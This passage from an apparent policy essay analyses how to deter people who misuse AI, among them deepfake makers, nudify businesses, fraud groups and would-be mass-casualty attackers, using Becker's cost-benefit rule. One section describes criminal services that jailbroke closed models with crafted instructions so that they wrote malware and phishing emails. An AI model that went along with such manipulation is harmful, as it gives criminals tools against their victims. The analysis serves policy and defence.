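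Filtering also affects people with lawful purposes. A vaccine researcher may need the same facts about viruses that a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues reported no loss of ability in filtered models, but only for subjects outside biology. Their strictest filter removed about one in twelve documents, many of them harmless. Better classifiers could keep more of the harmless documents but would need more computing power.

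A filtered model can still use scientific papers that a user gives it. This is the main weakness of filtering, but it also lets researchers supply the papers they need. A novice would first have to know which papers to look for. Closed-model providers could also make specialist material available to vetted scientists. Neither solution suits a laboratory that needs a model with built-in expertise and cannot send its data to an outside company. Because filtering would put such laboratories at a disadvantage, it is easiest to justify for narrow subjects in which a single misuse could kill many people.

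## Which offenders respond to threats, and which only to obstacles?

Whether a measure works depends on who the offender is. A filter that keeps weapons research out of a language model won't stop a teenager from using a nudify app. The threat of expulsion from school might, but it would do little to deter someone who expects to die in an attack.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, asks developers to describe the people they are worried about before they test a model. Zhang's profiles have six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These cover what an offender can do, but deterrence also depends on what offenders want, what they know of the law and what they have to lose.

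### People who target someone they know

Estimates of how many people make sexual deepfakes depend on what the survey asks. Hedrih's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (2026) reports that 3.2 percent of more than 7,000 people surveyed in Australia, Britain and the United States said they had made, shared or threatened to share one. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) found that 2 percent of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 had made one of someone else.

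Other surveys give much higher figures. Fowler, in *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*, describes a national survey of 1,314 American teenagers. It found that 11 percent of boys and 4 percent of girls had made AI pornography, according to CSBA's summary for Californian school boards, *New survey highlights teen struggles with AI-generated sexually explicit material*. But Common Sense Media (2026), the group behind the survey, counts images of fictional characters and of the teenagers themselves. The Jerusalem Post reports a study in which 55.3 percent of 557 American teenagers had made a "nudified" image. The researchers describe a shift away from sexting, so many of those images may also show the person who made them.

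The motives are often trivial. The 24 makers in Thorn's survey mentioned curiosity, sexual pleasure, revenge and dares. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Australian adults who had made and shared sexualized deepfakes. Some wanted to see what the tools could do or to amuse their male friends, and others wanted revenge on a former partner. Many played down the harm, and seven had also misused real intimate images.

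Ignorance of the law explains only part of this behaviour. Crest Advisory's *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* found that 14 percent of 1,700 people surveyed in England and Wales knew about the current legislation on deepfakes. A quarter of the same respondents saw nothing wrong with making and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, or felt neutral about it, according to the NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025). But people can know that an act is illegal without knowing the statute. In Thorn's survey, 80 percent thought it was illegal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of another minor, and 19 percent thought it was legal.

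None of the ten offenders Flynn and colleagues interviewed had faced legal consequences. Three of the 15 victims they interviewed had tried to report the abuse, and the police took no action. One offender avoided photographs that others could trace to him, so he had some fear of discovery, but it didn't stop him. Another said that anger after a break-up had left him "out of control". A warning is more likely to work on someone planning a joke than on either of these men.

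Thorn's figures allow a rough estimate of the real risk. Of the 24 makers, 65 percent had shared an image. Of 82 young people who knew that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, 21 percent told the police. In England and Wales, police identify a suspect in about 61 percent of recorded intimate-image offences. Multiplying the three gives

0.65 × 0.21 × 0.61 ≈ 0.08

or about one in twelve. The samples are small and the figures come from two countries. The result is probably too high, because it assumes that the victim finds out about every shared image. It is far above the risk for cybercrime, but still well below the 30 to 40 percent at which perceived risk began to matter to serious young offenders.

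A teenage offender is more likely to face trouble at home or school than a visit from the police. Among the 45 victims aged 13 to 17, 48 percent told a parent or other relative, 34 percent told their school, and 30 percent told the police. Trouble at home or school also comes sooner than a court case, and a teenager may fear it more.

Offenders of this kind also depend heavily on other companies. Of Thorn's makers, 70 percent had downloaded an app from their device's app store, 71 percent had found the tools through social media, and 53 percent had found them through search engines. Removing those routes would hinder them whether or not they feared the police.

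### Businesses that sell images or tools

None of the ten makers in Australia said they did it for money, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude from earlier research that financial gain is one of the main motives. The two findings probably describe different kinds of offenders, such as a person humiliating a former partner and a company selling subscriptions.

Of the four, a business is the closest to the offender in Becker's theory, because it can weigh a likely fine against its income. Many operators hide who owns the site, which shows they know they are taking a legal risk. So far the penalties have been small. The $100,000 that Briver agreed to pay in San Francisco is less than three months' income for an average nudify site, if the 85 sites that Indicator examined earn $36 million a year between them. A larger fine would deter more only if a court could find the owner and the money.

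Even if their owners stay anonymous, these businesses need customers to find and pay them, so they remain exposed to pressure on search engines, advertising platforms and payment firms.

### Fraud and cybercrime groups

Criminals have tried to sell AI to one another since at least 2023. *Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024) examined 212 malicious AI services from 2023. The researchers found 14 by searching underground markets and forums. The other 198 were projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where people share chatbots. About 93 percent of the services could write malicious code, and 42 percent could write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Prices ran up to $199 a month. WormGPT, one of the best-known services, took in $28,325 in cryptocurrency in less than two months.

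Most of these sellers had not built a model. The 198 public projects used five models between them, and only one, Pygmalion-13B, was open-weight. The other four were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the projects' creators had manipulated these models with carefully worded instructions.

That made the trade fragile. Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services, and only four still worked in March 2024, including FreedomGPT, which appears to have run on an open-weight model. Three had stopped working when OpenAI retired the models they used, and two when their websites shut down. WormGPT's seller announced its closure because of media attention, although no one had been arrested.

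Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, so a group today has less need for a company that can cut it off. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) describes Xanthorox, a cyberattack system that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and runs on private machines. Most criminals would still rather share tools, prompts and access than develop AI themselves, according to *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026).

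These offenders know the law and respond to risk mainly by taking precautions. The sellers took cryptocurrency, and one refused to deal with the researchers after they asked too many questions about the product. Buyers also risk being cheated. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and received nothing, and other customers complained of the same treatment. The resulting distrust is an obstacle, and British police added to it in the market for denial-of-service attacks by setting up fake booter sites.

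A fraudster also has to collect and spend the money. David Sanchez of Florida used AI to imitate a popular streamer's voice and persuaded the organisers of a cryptocurrency project to send him about $260,000. He converted much of it into dollars. He pleaded guilty to money laundering and identity theft and was sentenced to 47 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can block such transfers even when nobody knows who made the recording or which model produced it.

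### People planning mass casualties

Terrorist groups seek to gain publicity, legitimacy and recruits, and to intimidate people. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will help them gradually, especially with propaganda. A 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel argues that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable technology and that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical.

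Developers and government testers nevertheless treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible danger, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and makes nine testable predictions about how the first might happen. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges developers to give conventional attacks as much weight as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Filtering would help less against conventional attacks, because knowledge of ordinary weapons is much easier to find elsewhere.

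Punishment does little to deter an attacker who is ready to die. In Becker's rule, the punishment as this attacker perceives it, S, is close to zero, so the expected punishment is also close to zero, however likely capture is. An attacker who hopes for martyrdom may even see death as a gain.

Government protection removes the chance of capture. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over attacks that included the WannaCry ransomware, which had locked computers around the world the year before. North Korea was never likely to hand him over, and a longer maximum sentence would not have changed that.

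Some researchers think this view is too pessimistic about deterrence. Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins argued in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (2002) that even hardened terrorists dislike the risk that an operation will fail. They also pointed out that a terrorist group includes financiers, suppliers and leaders, many of whom want to live. Some attackers hope to escape. Whoever mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, tried to stay anonymous. The FBI concluded that the attacker was a government scientist, who killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him.

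The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo shows the danger of relying on fear of capture. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, partly to disrupt police raids they expected within days. A higher risk of capture seems to have hastened the attack. Technical difficulty had protected the public better. The group's earlier attempts to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin had failed, even though it had money and trained scientists.

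Hackers protected by their government can sometimes be influenced through it. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and the following year China promised not to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security firm FireEye recorded fewer Chinese intrusions in this period, although the decline had begun before the promise. Any deterrent effect probably came from the threat of sanctions against China, since the officers were safe at home.

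Fear of failure is therefore a reason to create obstacles. Suppose an attacker values success at V and has a probability q of achieving it. If punishment means nothing to this person, the attack seems worthwhile when

q × V > E

where E is the effort. Longer sentences appear nowhere in this rule. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge raises E and lowers q. Investigation also lowers q, but only if the police act before the attack.

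### The decision rule with numbers

The next table applies Becker's rule to each kind of offender. The numbers are invented, except for two in the fraud group. Its risk is the share of recorded frauds that led to a charge in England and Wales, and its felt punishment is roughly that of five years in prison in the earlier example. The last column shows the perceived risk needed to deter each group, which is the net gain divided by the felt punishment.

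| Offender and act | Gain minus effort (G − E) | Felt punishment (S) | Perceived risk (p) | Expected punishment (p × S) | Risk needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager makes an image of a classmate | $50 | $5,000 | 0 | $0 | 1% |
| Nudify business trades for a year | $300,000 | $1.5 million | 5% | $75,000 | 20% |
| Group commits one fraud | $4,500 | $200,000 | 1 in 220 | $909 | 2.25% |
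| Attacker expects to die | Above zero | 0 | Any | 0 | No risk is high enough |

All four offenders go ahead. Doubling S through longer sentences doesn't change the decision of the teenager, who expects no punishment, or the attacker, who does not mind it. It raises the fraud group's expected punishment to $1,818, which is still too low to deter it.

Attribution and investigation raise p, the chance of being caught. To deter the fraud group, that chance would have to rise about fivefold. A warning might be enough to deter the teenager, who only needs to believe there is a one percent chance of serious trouble. But if perceived risk has no effect below about 30 percent, the warning would fail too.

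Upstream controls make misuse take more effort. If the easiest tool no longer makes such images, and the teenager would pay $60 to avoid the trouble of finding another, they give up even if they don't fear being caught. The fraud group only has to switch to the next best model, which may cost a few dollars.

Intermediaries can raise the effort an offence takes and lower its gain at the same time. Suppose the nudify business takes in $500,000 a year and spends $200,000. If losing card payments cuts its income by two-thirds, to about $167,000, it makes a loss even if nobody prosecutes it. If banks block four-fifths of the fraud group's transfers, the average gain from a fraud falls from $5,000 to $1,000. Subtracting $500 of effort leaves $500, so the existing expected punishment of $909, which was too weak to deter before, is now enough.

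### Measures compared

Each cell in the table below gives a measure's likely effect on one kind of offender, with the strength of the evidence in brackets. "Moderate" means careful research supports the effect in a similar setting. "Weak" means the support comes from individual cases or from reasoning about how the offenders work. None of the evidence is rated "strong", because nobody has measured any of these effects on people who misuse open-weight models.

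| Measure and the term it changes | Someone the victim knows | Business selling images or tools | Fraud or cybercrime group | Person planning mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings (perceived p) | Put off some newcomers (moderate) | Little effect (weak) | Shorten intrusions without preventing them (moderate) | No effect on the committed (weak) |
| Attribution and investigation (p) | Help when victims report (weak) | Stop operators within reach of the police (weak) | Reduce attacks, often briefly (moderate) | Can stop a plot, but may not deter one (weak) |
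| Longer sentences (S) | Little effect (moderate) | Little effect while p is low (weak) | No consistent effect (moderate) | No effect on someone ready to die (weak) |
| Action by intermediaries (raises E, lowers G) | Large effect on people who rely on apps (weak) | Large effect (moderate) | Disrupts rented services and blocks payments (weak) | Helps mainly by restricting materials (weak) |
| Upstream controls (raise E) | Hinder people who cannot modify a model (weak) | Small effect, as operators can modify models (weak) | Small effect, as lawful users need the same abilities (weak) | Possibly large for biological weapons (moderate, from laboratory tests only) |

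Some of these ratings rely on evidence about other kinds of offending, which may not apply here. The evidence for payment pressure comes largely from sellers of counterfeit software and medicines, and a nudify site may find it easier than those sellers to move its customers to cryptocurrency. The rating for sentences in the first column draws on evidence that young Americans' offending barely changed when they became liable to adult punishment, but few of them had committed anything like intimate-image abuse.

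The columns also overlap. A teenager who sells deepfakes to classmates is also running a small business, and a fraud group may use sexual images for blackmail. Four of the victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed had faced demands for money from someone they had met online.

### How much one undeterred offender matters

Suppose 10,000 people each make ten abusive images a year. A measure that stops 9,000 of them cuts the total from 100,000 images to 10,000. If one more person ignores it, the total rises by ten, or 0.1 percent. Those ten images may devastate the people they show, but they hardly change the measure's overall success. A major supplier who ignored the measure, such as one of Civitai's most active uploaders, would have a larger effect.

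The arithmetic is different for mass casualties. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three parts:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × severity

Suppose 100 people would like to carry out an attack that could kill 10,000, and the threat of punishment deters 99 of them. If the remaining person has a 10 percent chance of success, the expected number of deaths is still 1,000. That person may also be more dangerous than the average of the original hundred, because threats are least likely to deter the most committed people.

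Halving the chance of success would halve the expected deaths, even if the attacker never thought about the police. The paper's best-supported concern is also about the success rate. It concludes that more conflict of the kind it studies, which excludes conflict between great powers, would probably make catastrophic attacks more likely to succeed, but it is less confident about the effect on their number and severity. A developer whose model could help kill thousands has to plan for even one user who ignores the law, whereas a law against deepfakes can do a lot of good even if thousands of people ignore it.
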